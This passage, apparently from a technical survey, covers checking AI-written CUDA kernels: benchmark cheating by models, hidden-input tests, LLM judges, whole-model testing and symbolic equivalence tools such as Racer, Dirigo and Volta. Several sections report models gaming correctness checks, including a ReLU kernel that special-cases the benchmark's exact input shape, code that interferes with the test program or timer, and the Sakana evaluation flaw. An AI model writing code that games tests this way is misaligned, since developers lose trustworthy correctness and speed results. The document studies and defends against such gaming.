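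| Model that wrote the code | Tasks with some cheating | Tasks with only cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, without further training | 10 | 0 |
| the same, trained on correctness and speed | 16 | 0 |
| the same, trained with grades as well | 8 | 0 |
| Kevin | 22 | 4 |

Training on correctness and speed alone seems to have increased cheating, and the grades seem to have reversed this. But with only 50 tasks, the difference between 16 and 8 could be partly chance. The running text of *StitchCUDA* gives 10 instead of 16 for the second model, although the counts for the three difficulty levels add up to 16.

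### The AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known case is a system that the Japanese startup Sakana AI presented in February 2025, which translates PyTorch code into CUDA and then evolves faster versions (Lange et al., 2025, *The AI CUDA Engineer*). The company claimed its kernels were 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's, but an outside reader found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some of them avoid the correctness check (Import AI, 2025). Sakana confirmed this, apologised and promised to revise the paper, according to a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

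Sakana's researchers published the revised work in September 2025 as *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, together with the robust-kbench suite. They ran a new version of their system on 200 KernelBench tasks and measured an average speedup of 3.13x. They then excluded tasks whose outputs were tiny or hardly varied, and tasks whose PyTorch code was needlessly slow. Their lists contain 88 such tasks. The average speedup on the remaining tasks was 1.49x.

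Hari and colleagues later reviewed kernels from Sakana's original archive. For each of their problems, they started with the fastest kernel recorded as correct and moved on to slower ones until their reviewer accepted one. They reviewed 450 kernels and accepted 52, although many of the rejected kernels may only have called PyTorch.

Some generated code interferes with the test program or its timer instead of computing the answer. Better inputs or tolerances won't prevent this, so developers have to secure the test program.

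### Three shortcuts

Most shortcuts leave the test program alone and compute a function that agrees with the reference on the test inputs. Such a shortcut is acceptable only if its results are right on the whole declared domain, regardless of what the developer or model intended or how large the speedup is.

The clearest failure is a ReLU kernel by GPT-5.5 described in *KernelBench-Verified*. In condensed form:

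```
if x has shape 4096 × 393216:
    return x
else:
    return cuda_relu(x)      # a complete, correct kernel
```

The kernel returns x instead of 0 when x is negative, but the benchmark's inputs are never negative, so the kernel passes and appears to run 374 times as fast as PyTorch. It also returns the input tensor itself, so a later operation that overwrites the output would change the input too.

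To expose this kernel, a test has to use negative values at exactly the benchmark's shape, because the kernel runs the correct code at any other shape. The negated inputs in *KernelBench-Verified* meet this requirement.

GPT-5.5's cumulative product kernel is a more borderline case. Each output is the previous one times the next input, y_j = y_(j−1) · x_j, and the kernel leaves the rest of a row at 0 once the product has underflowed. This is wrong only if an infinity or NaN comes later in the row, because every output from that point on should be NaN. If all inputs are finite, the kernel matches any program that multiplies from left to right.

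But PyTorch may not multiply in that order on a GPU. In the row (10⁻³⁰, 10⁻³⁰, 10³⁰, 10³⁰), the exact final product is 1. Multiplying from left to right in fp32 underflows at the second number and gives 0. A parallel program that multiplies the numbers in pairs gets 0 · ∞, which is NaN. Whether the kernel is wrong on such a row depends on which of these answers is taken as correct.

The third kernel, written by a Gemini Flash model, divides 32 vectors by the constant √32 instead of by their combined norm. The squared norm is the sum of the vectors' squared lengths, so √32 is correct if every vector has length 1. The preceding step should ensure this, but it can't scale a vector of zeros to length 1. If m of the 32 vectors are zero, the correct divisor is √(32 − m). With one zero vector, the kernel's outputs are 1.6% too small.

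The test would probably miss this error even if its inputs produced a zero vector. Together, the 32 vectors have 16,384 elements and a final length of 1, so a typical element is about 0.008. A 1.6% error in that element is roughly 0.0001, and the tolerance is ten times as large. Unless the developer has ruled out zero vectors, the kernel is wrong, and its speedup is only 1.1x.

### Simplifications that are correct

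Some kernels that skip nearly all the work are still correct. In KernelBench's Problem 80, the reference multiplies the input by a weight matrix and keeps only the largest value m in each row. It then subtracts the row's mean, which is also m because the row now holds one number, leaving 0. The final step, GELU, maps 0 to 0. A kernel that returns zeros without reading its input is therefore correct for all finite inputs and weights, as long as nothing overflows.

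*KernelBench-Verified* found two more such tasks, Problems 23 and 83, that remained after the benchmark's earlier repairs. GPT-5.5 returned zeros for all three and appeared to be between 34 and 235 times as fast as PyTorch. No hidden input can catch this, because zero is the right answer for every input. To look for other constant tasks, the researchers ran all 250 references with three random seeds on each of their four versions of the inputs. Only these three always gave the same output. The researchers removed them from the benchmark, which makes sense for measuring speed.

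Problem 23 takes the mean of the output of a group normalisation. This mean is zero in a new module but generally not after training, because group normalisation has a learned scale and offset by default. Their argument that the mean is zero for any weights therefore doesn't cover trained modules, and a kernel that returns zeros is wrong unless the developer has promised to use only untrained ones.

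*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* gives two kernels as examples of cheating, though both use methods that are correct for finite inputs. The first is for a task that applies softmax to a single number, which always gives 1, so the kernel returns tanh(1) times a constant and runs 124 times as fast as PyTorch. The second multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix. PyTorch's version builds the full diagonal matrix, including the zeros, while the kernel multiplies each row by one number and runs 51 times as fast.

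The diagonal kernel has a different fault. The kernel processes 128 columns at a time, and when the width isn't a multiple of 128, the threads past the end of a row write zeros at the start of the next row. Depending on timing, these zeros can replace correct results. The benchmark's matrix has a width that is a multiple of 128, so the fault never shows.

An identity can also look valid but hold only under a hidden condition. *KernelBench-Verified* accepts as genuine a simplification for Problem 44, which averages the output of a transposed convolution. Each input value is multiplied by every weight in the filter, so the sum of all outputs is the sum of the inputs times the sum of the weights. This is exact only if the layer keeps its whole output. With padding, a transposed convolution discards values at the edges, so the sum should exclude the products that went into them.

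Considering the domain would also change how Hari and colleagues classify some kernels. They accept a kernel that keeps a processed copy of the weights and doesn't update it when the originals change, because this barely affects its speed. Training changes the weights at every step, so such a kernel is wrong if the domain includes training.

### Hidden inputs

A direct way to catch shortcuts such as the ReLU kernel is to test on inputs the model never sees. In *KernelBench-Verified*, this lowered GPT-5.5's average speedup on single-operation tasks from 1.37 to 1.17, relative to PyTorch without TF32. On chains of operations, where shortcuts are harder to find, the speedup fell from 0.88 to 0.85, relative to PyTorch with TF32.

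Hidden inputs lose their value if a search receives the hidden test results after every attempt, because it can adjust its code to those tests even without seeing the inputs. *KernelBench-Verified* warns of this and tested only models that had a single turn per attempt. Developers who run longer searches can keep a separate set of tests for the final decision. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) studies thousands of optimisation runs in a similar way, judging the code on tasks withheld from the agents.

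An impossible running time is another warning sign. The ReLU task has to read and write 12.9 gigabytes in total, which takes at least 2.7 milliseconds on the H200 GPU used in the test. A kernel that returns its input unchanged takes only microseconds. Stanford Scaling Intelligence recommends comparing kernels' running times with such limits. Hari and colleagues automated this check, but it caught few shortcuts because most, such as the constant norm with its speedup of 1.1, were not fast enough to break a physical limit.

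### Changing the prompt

KernelBench's standard prompt shows the model the function that generates the test inputs, including their shapes and distribution. *KernelBench-Verified* removed this information from the prompts for the four kernels it judged to be cheating, then asked for new kernels. None of the four faults came back.

This is weak evidence for the method. The paper doesn't report a retry with the original prompt, and a rare mistake would probably disappear on a second try. One of the four, the hinge loss that uses the wrong axis, looks like an ordinary indexing error that a model could make without knowing the inputs. Withholding the sizes also prevents legitimate tuning to a shape, and someone has to write a new description of the inputs for every task.

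Telling a model not to cheat works less well. Hari and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini such instructions across four versions of their agent. Attempts that only called PyTorch fell from 536 to 95, but attempts flagged for other shortcuts rose from 97 to 126. The model mostly followed the specific rule about PyTorch, but the general prohibition had no consistent effect.

### Rules on source code

Automatic rules can enforce a ban on particular functions, as in Kevin's training. They take little compute and run before the kernel does, but they check only the program's text and so can't establish which function it computes. GPT-5.5's ReLU file contains a real CUDA kernel, and its shortcut calls no PyTorch operator, so a rule against such operators would accept the file.

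Li, Zhang and colleagues also tried rules of this kind but gave them up because strict rules rejected correct solutions and loose ones missed hardcoded outputs. They point out that Kevin, whose training had included such rules, still cheated on 22 of their 50 tasks.

### Language models as judges

A language model can read a kernel and reason about inputs that nobody has tested, but it makes mistakes. For robust-kbench, Sakana's researchers measured how often. They wrote separate prompts for three kinds of error and tuned each on 30 kernels, half of them correct, so guessing would have been 50% accurate.

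| Type of error | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Compilation | 82% |
| Memory access | 80% |
| Numerical results | 73% |

With only 30 kernels, the true accuracy for numerical results could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 86%. The figures also seem to come from the kernels used for tuning, though *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* reports similar performance on about 20 new kernels.

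A judge with 73% accuracy raises many false alarms when most kernels are correct. Suppose 5% of kernels are wrong, and the judge is right 73% of the time about both correct and incorrect ones. Of 1,000 kernels, it would flag about 37 of the 50 wrong ones and 257 of the 950 correct ones, so seven out of eight alarms would be false. Sakana's system avoids this problem by using the judges only to choose which four of eight candidates to test on a GPU first. For forward passes, this raised the share of valid kernels among those tested from 55–70% to 80–85%.

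After testing, *KernelBench-Verified* used two LLM judges to review 453 fast kernels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14 and GPT-5.5 flagged 40. They agreed on six, whereas independent guesses would have overlapped on about one. The researchers reviewed these six by hand and upheld the flags on four, or 0.9% of all the kernels.

Another 42 kernels were flagged by only one judge. GPT-5.5 alone flagged 34, mostly over NaNs and similar edge cases, so whether these are wrong depends on the declared domain. Claude alone flagged eight, which *KernelBench-Verified* describes as incorrect simplifications of transposed convolutions whose errors stay within the tolerance. They may be of the kind that ignores discarded edges. If that description is right, these eight also compute the wrong function, which brings the total to 12 kernels, or 2.6%. Requiring both judges to agree would then have found four wrong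 kernels and missed these eight. Nobody planted known faults among the 453 kernels, so the number that both judges missed is unknown.

Code that has no effect can also mislead judges. Sakana's softmax kernel still contains the loops of a full convolution, but never uses their result. The compiler presumably deletes them, which would explain the 124-fold speedup. A judge who checks only whether every operation appears in the source would find the convolution there.

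A judge can be right to flag a kernel but wrong about why. Both judges flagged the cumulative product. GPT-5.5 correctly pointed to NaNs and infinities that follow a zero. Claude wrongly claimed that the kernel would leave zeros in place of the correct products if the inputs were 1 or larger. The kernel stops only when the product is exactly 0. A developer could have refuted Claude's explanation by running the kernel on the row (2, 3, 4), for which it returns the correct products 2, 6 and 24.

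## Testing the replacement inside a whole model

A kernel can pass every test in isolation and still change the behavior of the model that contains it. Its errors carry into later layers and, in training, into later steps. Inside the model, the kernel also receives inputs that random tests lack and runs alongside other work on the GPU.

### How small errors add up

Suppose each of k steps adds a small error to the same number. As in a long sum, independent errors with mean zero typically total about √k·σ, where σ is their standard deviation. If every error also contains the same bias b, the biases add up to k·b. With σ = 10⁻³ and b = 10⁻⁴:

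| Steps k | Random part, √k·σ | Bias, k·b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 |

On a single call, the bias is a tenth of the random error, so a tolerance that accepts ordinary rounding also accepts the bias. After 10,000 steps, the bias has grown to ten times the random error. The instance-normalisation kernel with the wrong sign before ε has a bias of this kind. A tiny bias can do more harm in training than in a single forward pass, because training runs take many thousands of steps, while models rarely have much more than a hundred layers.

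Layers can also magnify the errors they receive. El arar and colleagues show that the relative error of a layer's output is at most about κ · (e + ε), where e is the largest relative error in the layer's input and ε is the error of its own sums. The factor κ combines the condition numbers of those sums and of the activation function. If κ were 2 in every layer, an error in the first of 24 layers could grow by a factor of up to 2²³, or about 8 million. Real errors usually grow far less because they partly cancel. But the bound depends on the largest input error, so one bad element can affect every output of the next layer.

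*Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2025) traces a training failure to biased rounding in flash attention, a widely used fused attention kernel written by people. Users had reported for more than two years that when GPT-2 models were trained with this kernel in bf16, the loss could suddenly explode after several thousand steps.

For each token, the kernel adds up value vectors, each weighted by exp(score − highest score). If two tokens tie for the highest score, both get a weight of exactly 1. When their values were negative, rounding the sum to bf16 tended to push it further from zero. In one example, −4.70399 became −4.71875, an error of 0.31%. This is below the unit roundoff of bf16, so any workable bf16 tolerance would accept it. But the errors had the same sign, and the backward pass turned them into weight updates that pointed in similar directions at every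 step.

Qiu and Yao tested this explanation by changing the number that the kernel subtracts from tied scores, so that every weight stays below 1. In exact arithmetic, softmax gives the same result whatever number is subtracted. With this change, a small GPT-2 model trained for 600,000 steps without the explosion.

### Inputs that only training produces

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, describe a less visible failure in FlashAttention-3, which was also written by people. They trained a model with 450 million parameters on 50 billion tokens. After about 25 billion tokens, the gradients began to grow, eventually a thousandfold. No NaN appeared, but the final loss was 0.2 nats higher than with fp32 attention (about 22% higher perplexity). Recomputing the backward pass of just two layers in fp32 removed almost all of the excess gradient.

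The median error of the query gradient was 0.26% on a suite of synthetic inputs and 773% on inputs recorded from those two layers. The exact gradient for a query is α · Σ g_j k_j, where α is a constant, the k_j are the key vectors and the numbers g_j add up to zero, so adding the same vector to every key doesn't change the gradient. The kernel rounds each g_j to bf16, so their sum may no longer be zero.

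Chen and colleagues give an example with four keys that all have 65,536 as their first coordinate, α = 1/8 and g = (1 + 3/1024, −1, −3/1024, 0). The first coordinate of the gradient should be 0 because the entries of g sum to 0. But bf16 rounds 1 + 3/1024 to 1, so the rounded entries sum to −3/1024 and the kernel returns −24.

This rounding error stays small with random keys because they scatter around zero. In the two failing layers, the keys had grown large and most queries put nearly all their attention on a single key. The true gradient was then close to zero, and the rounding error was many times larger.

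Testing on recorded activations can catch this kind of error only if they come from a run that used the replacement. The two layers never reached this state when the gradients were accurate, and on activations from the fp32 run, FlashAttention-3 was as accurate as another bf16 kernel. A tester who recorded activations from a model trained with the reference would therefore have accepted FlashAttention-3. In the run that used it, the error in one layer had reached 4.5 times the size of the gradient by 23 billion tokens, shortly before the gradients visibly began to grow.

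Repairs need the same testing. Chen and colleagues ran Qiu and Yao's released code on the recorded inputs and measured an error of 1,307%, higher than the original kernel's. Their own repair, which restores the zero sum after rounding, reduced the error to 0.34%. Training with it matched the final loss of fp32 attention, but each step took 4.7% longer. They tested it on only one model size.

### Faults that need other work on the GPU

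A test of a single kernel usually runs it alone and waits for it to finish. A model may run several streams, which are queues of GPU work that can execute at the same time. A kernel that doesn't wait for another stream to finish copying its input may read old data.

*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 failures in model training at ByteDance, several of them caused by timing. In one run on about a thousand GPUs, engineers spent five days on an anomaly that appeared after about 3,080 steps. The cause was a seven-year-old race condition in PyTorch's backward kernel for embeddings, which corrupted a few rows when rare token patterns occurred. At the first affected step, the loss was off by only 10⁻⁵. Other cases involved a Triton kernel that lacked a necessary barrier and code that wrongly assumed a tensor was contiguous.

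OpGuard computes a short fingerprint of the tensors at each operation in two runs and reports the first place where their bits differ. It found corruptions too small for a tolerance-based tool, which flagged only 11 of the 20 failures. But a correct rewritten kernel may round differently from the reference, so the method is more useful for comparing two runs of the rewritten kernel than for comparing it with the reference. OpGuard makes training 25% to 44% slower in its usual mode.

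### Comparing layers

A tester can also compare the reference and the candidate layer by layer within a tolerance. Recording the inputs of every layer in the reference model and giving them to the candidate's layers one at a time shows which layer is wrong, but not how errors build up. Running the whole candidate model shows the build-up, because each layer receives the errors of the ones before it, but a large difference in a late layer may then come from any earlier one.

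Correct replacement code can still cause some large differences. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router network scores parts of the model to choose which ones process each token. If two parts have nearly equal scores, rounding can change which one is chosen, which changes the layer's whole output for that token.

### Comparing probabilities and generated text

For a language model, the tester can give both versions the same text and compare their probabilities for the next token. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p · ln(p/q), where p and q are the reference's and the candidate's probabilities. If the reference gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the candidate gives them 0.6 and 0.4, both rank the first token higher, but the divergence is 0.23 and sampling from the candidate will produce the second token four times as often. A kernel that fails on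 only a few texts, such as very long ones, may barely change the average divergence over many texts.

Differences in generated text are harder to interpret. In greedy decoding, the model always picks the token with the highest score. If the two highest scores are 12.500 and 12.498, a rounding difference of 0.003 can reverse their order. The two versions then continue different texts, so every later token may differ even though both versions are correct. If such a reversal happens at one token in 200, only 28% of 256-token texts will be identical.

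*FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that puts generated kernels into whole models. The team first compared its own implementations of 47 models with established software such as vLLM. On H200 GPUs, 28.5% of the texts from Llama 3.1 matched exactly, but only 1.3% of those from Qwen3-Next did.

To avoid this problem, they use teacher forcing, in which both versions read the reference's text and predict the next token at every position. A near-tie then counts as a single disagreement. They also recompile the reference and run it again to see how often correct runs disagree.

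Their pass mark is still generous. A candidate gets full credit for a text if it disagrees at no more positions than this second run does. Above that level, its credit falls steadily, reaching zero at 50% disagreement. A candidate passes with an average credit of 0.9, so if correct runs disagree at 1% of positions, one that disagrees at nearly 6% can pass.

### Benchmark scores and loss curves

Benchmark scores show whether a change affects useful answers, but are insensitive to small faults. A score of 80% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a kernel that makes one answer in 100 wrong could easily go unnoticed. A more sensitive test is to give both versions the same questions and count the answers that change from right to wrong.

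A loss curve can also look normal while something is badly wrong. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe how copies of the weights on different GPUs drifted apart during the training of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model. The loss looked normal, and the developers took ten days to notice the drift. In one of Chen and colleagues' runs, training with a partially repaired FlashAttention-3 was stable and the loss stayed within 0.02 nats of the fp32 run, but the median query gradient error on recorded inputs was still 219%.

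Some faults arise after the model has computed its probabilities, so comparing only the probabilities would miss them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes new code for choosing tokens, deployed on 25 August 2025, that triggered a hidden bug in XLA, the compiler the company used for Google's TPU chips. The bug affected an operation that finds the most probable tokens, and InfoQ (2025) reports that it disrupted requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The fault was in the compiler rather than in model-written code, but a rewritten kernel also passes through a compiler.

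### How many speedups survive stricter checks

In September 2026, Agarwal and colleagues published a study of how much of a real model's running time generated kernels could affect. They first had to check which of their kernels were correct, because KernelBench's bf16 tolerance accepts an all-zero output on four of the 60 tasks they used.

Two of their own kernels had passed because of this. One applied softmax to pieces of 1,024 elements instead of whole rows, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. For two days they considered it their best result. The other wrote only 0.3% of its output, and they investigated it only because its 283-times speedup was physically impossible. A scan of the source code for forbidden shortcuts had not flagged either kernel.

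They then required every kernel with a claimed speedup to pass four checks:

- The norm of the error must be below 2% of the norm of the reference output, and the largest error below 5% of the largest output.
- The share of the output that the kernel has written must match the share of nonzero values in the reference output.
- Known properties of the operation must hold, for example that the rows of a softmax add up to 1.
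- The speedup must hold up in a new timing run against PyTorch, with and without its compiler.

The second check would miss the faulty softmax kernel, because that kernel fills its whole output. The first check would catch it easily, since its values are about 384 times too large. Agarwal and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that any one of the first three checks would catch both faulty kernels.

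The study left out the four tasks that accept zeros. On the other 56, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for 91.1%, and 22 kernels had speedups that passed all four checks, with a median speedup of 1.235 times. Three claimed speedups disappeared in repeat timings. The total number of claimed speedups is unclear, because the study also gives 22 of 56 (39.3%) as the share before verification.

The operations that such kernels could plausibly improve took up from 8.9% of the running time in a language model with 70 billion parameters to 58.2% in a recommendation model. Language models spend most of their time on matrix multiplication and attention, which already have highly tuned kernels. The study estimates overall gains of 1.3% to 2.5% for language models, but these figures seem to use the higher success rate and speedup measured on recommendation tasks. With the KernelBench results, the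 gain would be about 0.7% to 1.3%, which is small given the risk of a wrong kernel.

### Generated kernels in running models

Agarwal and colleagues calculated these gains without putting the kernels into the models. Oliaro and colleagues installed two sets of kernels from each of five agents in 11 models. All the kernels had passed tests in isolation, but only 22 of the 110 combinations ran correctly without changes.

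Most of the failures were easy to notice. Of the removed kernels for which a cause was found, 86% conflicted with the compiler or crashed at untested shapes. But some sets of kernels passed every kernel test and then corrupted the model's output. One set made the image generator FLUX produce only textures, and another made the video model Oasis return NaNs.

Kernels that pass alone can also fail when combined. Of 71 kernels for whole layers that had passed alone, 26 (37%) returned wrong results once the same agent's kernels replaced the smaller operations inside them. Accumulated rounding or mismatched assumptions about shapes or memory layout may explain some of these failures. When the agents instead built the layer kernels on their finished smaller kernels, 80 were correct and at least as fast as the production code, up from 45.

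## Checking every input by symbolic comparison and proof

Testing a kernel on particular numbers can miss a fault that only other numbers expose. Symbolic execution runs the kernel on variables instead, so each output becomes a formula in the inputs. If the candidate's formulas equal the reference's, the two programs agree on every input of that shape, apart from rounding. Several systems built in 2025 and 2026 check GPU kernels this way, and others have language models write formal proofs.

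### Two ways to rotate a vector

Vu and Tan illustrate their system, Racer, using a known bug in vLLM's code for rotary embeddings. A rotary embedding encodes a token's position by splitting a vector into pairs of numbers and rotating each pair (a, b) to (a·c − b·s, a·s + b·c), where c and s are the cosine and sine of an angle. GPT-J models pair neighbouring numbers, so a vector of four numbers is split into (x₀, x₁) and (x₂, x₃). GPT-NeoX models pair the first half with the second half, which gives (x₀, x₂) and (x₁, x₃). The bug was that vLLM used the GPT-NeoX pairing for GPT-J models.

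Racer runs both kernels on the same variables and compares the formulas for each output cell. For the first cell it gets:

```
candidate:   c0*x0 - s0*x2
reference:   c0*x0 - s0*x1
difference:  s0*(x1 - x2)
```

If the difference simplified to 0, the cell would be correct for all inputs. Here it doesn't, so Racer looks for values that make it non-zero. With s₀ = 1, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the difference is 1, and Racer reports these values as a counterexample.

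A random test against the right reference would have caught this bug too, since the two outputs agree only if s₀ = 0 or x₁ = x₂. Comparing formulas is more useful for faults like the hardshrink kernel's, which appears only at one exact input value, or the instance-normalisation kernel's, which is smaller than the tolerance. Two formulas that differ by 2ε are unequal however small ε is.

### From formulas to production kernels

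Racer works on PTX, the lowest-level instruction language that NVIDIA documents. CUDA C++ and Triton both compile to PTX, so Racer can compare kernels written in either. It calculates memory addresses as ordinary numbers but keeps tensor values and uninitialised memory as variables, so a sum that starts from an uncleared cell has an extra term in its formula. Racer can also detect when a kernel writes to an address outside its tensors.

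Racer runs each thread in a block until the thread ends or reaches a barrier, then runs the next thread. That order could hide a missing barrier, because the resulting formula is still correct if the thread that writes a value runs before the thread that reads it. Racer therefore records every read and write between two barriers and reports conflicting accesses as a race. It collects atomic additions and adds them up at the next barrier or at the end of the kernel, since their order makes no difference in exact arithmetic. If the kernel uses the old value that an atomic operation returns, the order matters, so Racer stops.

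Most output cells of a kernel have the same formula with different variables. Racer proves that the reference's and the rewrite's formulas for one cell are equivalent, then checks whether renaming the variables turns them into the two formulas for another cell. If it does, the proof also holds for that cell. For one attention kernel, 16 proofs covered 2,048 cells and cut the total time from 205 seconds to 17. Across 40 correct kernels, reusing proofs cut the average time from 14.5 seconds to 6.

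The algebra software sometimes can't simplify the difference to zero even though the formulas are equal, so Racer then substitutes exact fractions for the variables. A non-zero result proves that the programs differ, but a zero doesn't prove that they are equivalent. As a last resort, Racer passes the formulas to Z3, a solver that searches for values satisfying given conditions and can find a boundary such as x = λ. If Z3 can't determine whether the programs are equivalent either, Racer reports Unknown.

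All these steps were necessary. Racer exposed 35 of its 82 bugs by reporting a race or memory fault. Of the other 47, simplification settled one, substitution 36 and Z3 four. Vu and Tan settled the last six, which had remained Unknown, by reading the code and formulas themselves.

### Bugs in production libraries

The paper on Racer, from October 2026, reports results for 2,408 kernels from 41 code repositories:

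| Outcome | Kernels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved equivalent in at least one configuration, with no sign of a bug | 1,698 | 70.5% |
| Possible bug | 197 | 8.2% |
| Timed out | 14 | 0.6% |
| Racer refused to run the kernel | 499 | 20.7% |

Of the 82 bugs Vu and Tan count, 76 were new. Library developers or independent contributors have confirmed 41 of the new bugs, and 29 are already fixed. They have confirmed all 11 new bugs in flash-linear-attention but only five of the 23 in FlagGems. The total of 82 doesn't give an error rate, because it counts distinct bugs rather than faulty kernels. It also doesn't measure the quality of model-written code, since most of these kernels come from production libraries and aren't known to be written by language models.

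Vu and Tan estimated that exhaustive differential testing would expose 47 of the 82 bugs by assessing each bug, not by running such a test. For each one, they assumed a tester with unlimited computing power, an independent reference and a launch configuration that triggers the bug, and asked whether trying every tensor input would produce a difference above the tolerance. They concluded that it would for the seven bugs that need rare values and for 40 others that give plainly wrong outputs.

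Better tests could still find some of the remaining 35. Eleven depend on conditions that a tester can vary but the existing tests never did, such as leftover memory, tensor layouts or parameter settings. The estimate shows what trying more input values can achieve, and Vu and Tan don't present it as a limit on testing in general.

### One output position, every input

Dirigo, which Biberstein and colleagues presented in September 2026, checks one output position at a time. A bug that only rare inputs trigger often affects many positions. For example, only unusual values trigger the bug with the half-summed column before GELU, but they can occur in any column. Checking a single position for all inputs can therefore find a bug that a test on random inputs misses, even if the test compares millions of positions.

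Dirigo accepts the PyTorch program itself as the reference, whereas Racer needs a kernel. Dirigo runs the reference and the rewritten program several times with different tensors, records their PyTorch operations and kernel launches, and checks that these stay the same from run to run. It then executes each kernel symbolically with the thread number as a variable, so one symbolic run can cover all 2,097,152 threads of the kernel in the GELU example. Where the code branches on the thread number, the run splits in two. A typical kernel in the study needed only three symbolic runs.

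Next, Dirigo picks an output position and works backwards to the inputs that affect it. Fixing the position turns all addresses into plain numbers and leaves only a formula over the inputs. Z3 then searches for input values that make the candidate's formula differ from the reference's.

Biberstein and colleagues ran Dirigo on 6,988 kernels from Sakana AI's archive, all written by a language model for KernelBench's chains of operations and all accepted by differential testing:

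| Outcome | Kernels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 600 | 8.6% |
| Correct at every position checked, at least five | 3,341 | 47.8% |
| No verdict within the time limit | 1,175 | 16.8% |
| Unsupported code | 1,872 | 26.8% |

Dirigo also proved 1,646 kernels correct at every position. These are presumably among the 3,341 in the second row, so Dirigo fully verified just under a quarter of the archive's accepted kernels. Of the 3,941 kernels with a verdict, 15% were wrong, but the error rate may be different for kernels that timed out or used unsupported code.

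Of the 600, 226 compute the wrong result. For each of these, Dirigo ran both original programs on a counterexample and confirmed a difference well above the tolerance. The count excludes another 221 mismatches that Dirigo couldn't confirm this way, so it may be too low. Dirigo reported the other 374 of the 600 for breaking the rules of CUDA, for instance through a race or a read outside a tensor, and some of these may always give the right answer on current GPUs.

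The archive also contains many near-copies, so the same mistake can be counted many times. The 600 kernels cover 68 tasks, and 135 of the 226 wrong results come from three tasks in which the kernels dropped, added or reordered an operation.

Dirigo exposed 218 of the 226 wrong results at the first output position it tried, which supports checking positions instead of inputs. Finding rarer faults required choosing positions well. Dirigo starts with those written by the first and last threads, where boundary errors are likely. It found one rare fault after 32 positions, while checking the output in order had not found it after 668.

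Dirigo found 93% of the bugs within a minute, but proving that a kernel has none takes much longer. Biberstein and colleagues estimate that, on 40 processor threads, the proof would take less than an hour for 58% of the programs without a known bug and seven years for the slowest.

### Deciding whether two exponentials are equal

General solvers such as Z3 have trouble with exponentials, which every attention kernel contains. Volta, the tool presented in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, has its own method for them. Like Racer, Volta turns PTX code into formulas. To compare two fractions, it multiplies each numerator by the other denominator and collects terms. For a softmax of two numbers, with and without subtracting a value m from the inputs, the question is whether

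e^x₀ / (e^x₀ + e^x₁) = e^(x₀−m) / (e^(x₀−m) + e^(x₁−m)).

Both cross-products equal e^(2x₀−m) + e^(x₀+x₁−m), so the fractions are equal for all values of x₀, x₁ and m.

The paper proves that collecting terms always settles such questions when the exponents are polynomials. Suppose a sum of terms p·e^h is zero for all inputs, where each p and h is a polynomial and no two exponents differ by only a constant. Then every p must be zero. As one variable grows, the term with the fastest-growing exponent eventually outweighs all the others, so they can't cancel it. The proof doesn't cover exponentials inside exponentials, as in a softmax of a softmax.

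Volta verified three versions of FlashAttention in about 160 seconds each. Z3 could not verify any of them, even after more than five minutes with the rule e^x · e^y = e^(x+y) supplied. Volta also proved a model-written convolution equivalent to its reference in 46 seconds, and did the same for three matrix multiplications written by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in 40 to 55 seconds each.

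Volta handles a narrower range of kernels than Racer. It doesn't support square roots, which most normalisation layers need, and it can't handle code that branches on tensor values, as sorting does. It also compares only the first thread block of each program, on the assumption that the others behave the same way. The comparison fails if the candidate divides the work among blocks differently from the reference. Vu and Tan ran Volta on their 82 bugs, and it detected nine. It often missed bugs because it didn't support an instruction in the kernel.

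### Random tests without rounding

Random testing can also avoid tolerances if it uses modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division by a prime p. With p = 101, the sum 60 + 70 is 29. Division is also exact. Dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 51, because 2 · 51 = 102, which leaves a remainder of 1. Without rounding, reordering a sum never changes the result, so a test can require the outputs to match exactly.

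The chance of missing an error also has a known upper bound. If two programs compute different polynomials modulo p, of degree at most d, they agree on a random input with probability at most d/p. The difference in the rotary example, s₀(x₁ − x₂), has degree 2, so one test with p = 101 misses it at most 2% of the time. Five independent tests all miss it with a probability of at most about 3 in a billion, and a single test with a prime near two billion lowers the bound to about 1 in a billion. An ordinary random test has no such guarantee, because the outputs of two different programs can differ by less than the tolerance.

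*Mirage* (2024) presents a system that searches for faster versions of tensor programs and checks them with random tests of this kind. It extends the polynomial method to a restricted class of programs, which *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* describes as built from multilinear operations (such as matrix multiplication), division and exponentials. ReLU and maximum don't fit the method because they depend on which number is larger, and remainders have no natural order. For example, 100 and −1 are the same number modulo 101.

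*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* disputes Mirage's guarantee for programs with exponentials and argues that the procedure lacks a proof of soundness. Mirage tests programs in its own representation, so it can't directly check a CUDA kernel from a language model.

### Having a model write the proof

A formal proof can cover programs that automatic comparison can't handle, but someone has to write it. In *ProofWright*, Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2025) had a language model write proofs for generated CUDA kernels. The model adds annotations stating which thread uses which memory locations, and VerCors, a program verifier that tracks permission to use memory, checks them. A thread needs full permission for a location to write to it, and any fraction of that permission to read it. Two threads can't both hold full permission for the same location, so a kernel in which both might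 write to it fails the check.

On KernelBench's single-operation tasks, the system proved 74% of the kernels free of races and invalid memory accesses, taking about three minutes per kernel on average. It proved only 14% equivalent to the PyTorch reference, and all of those kernels implement operations that treat each element separately.

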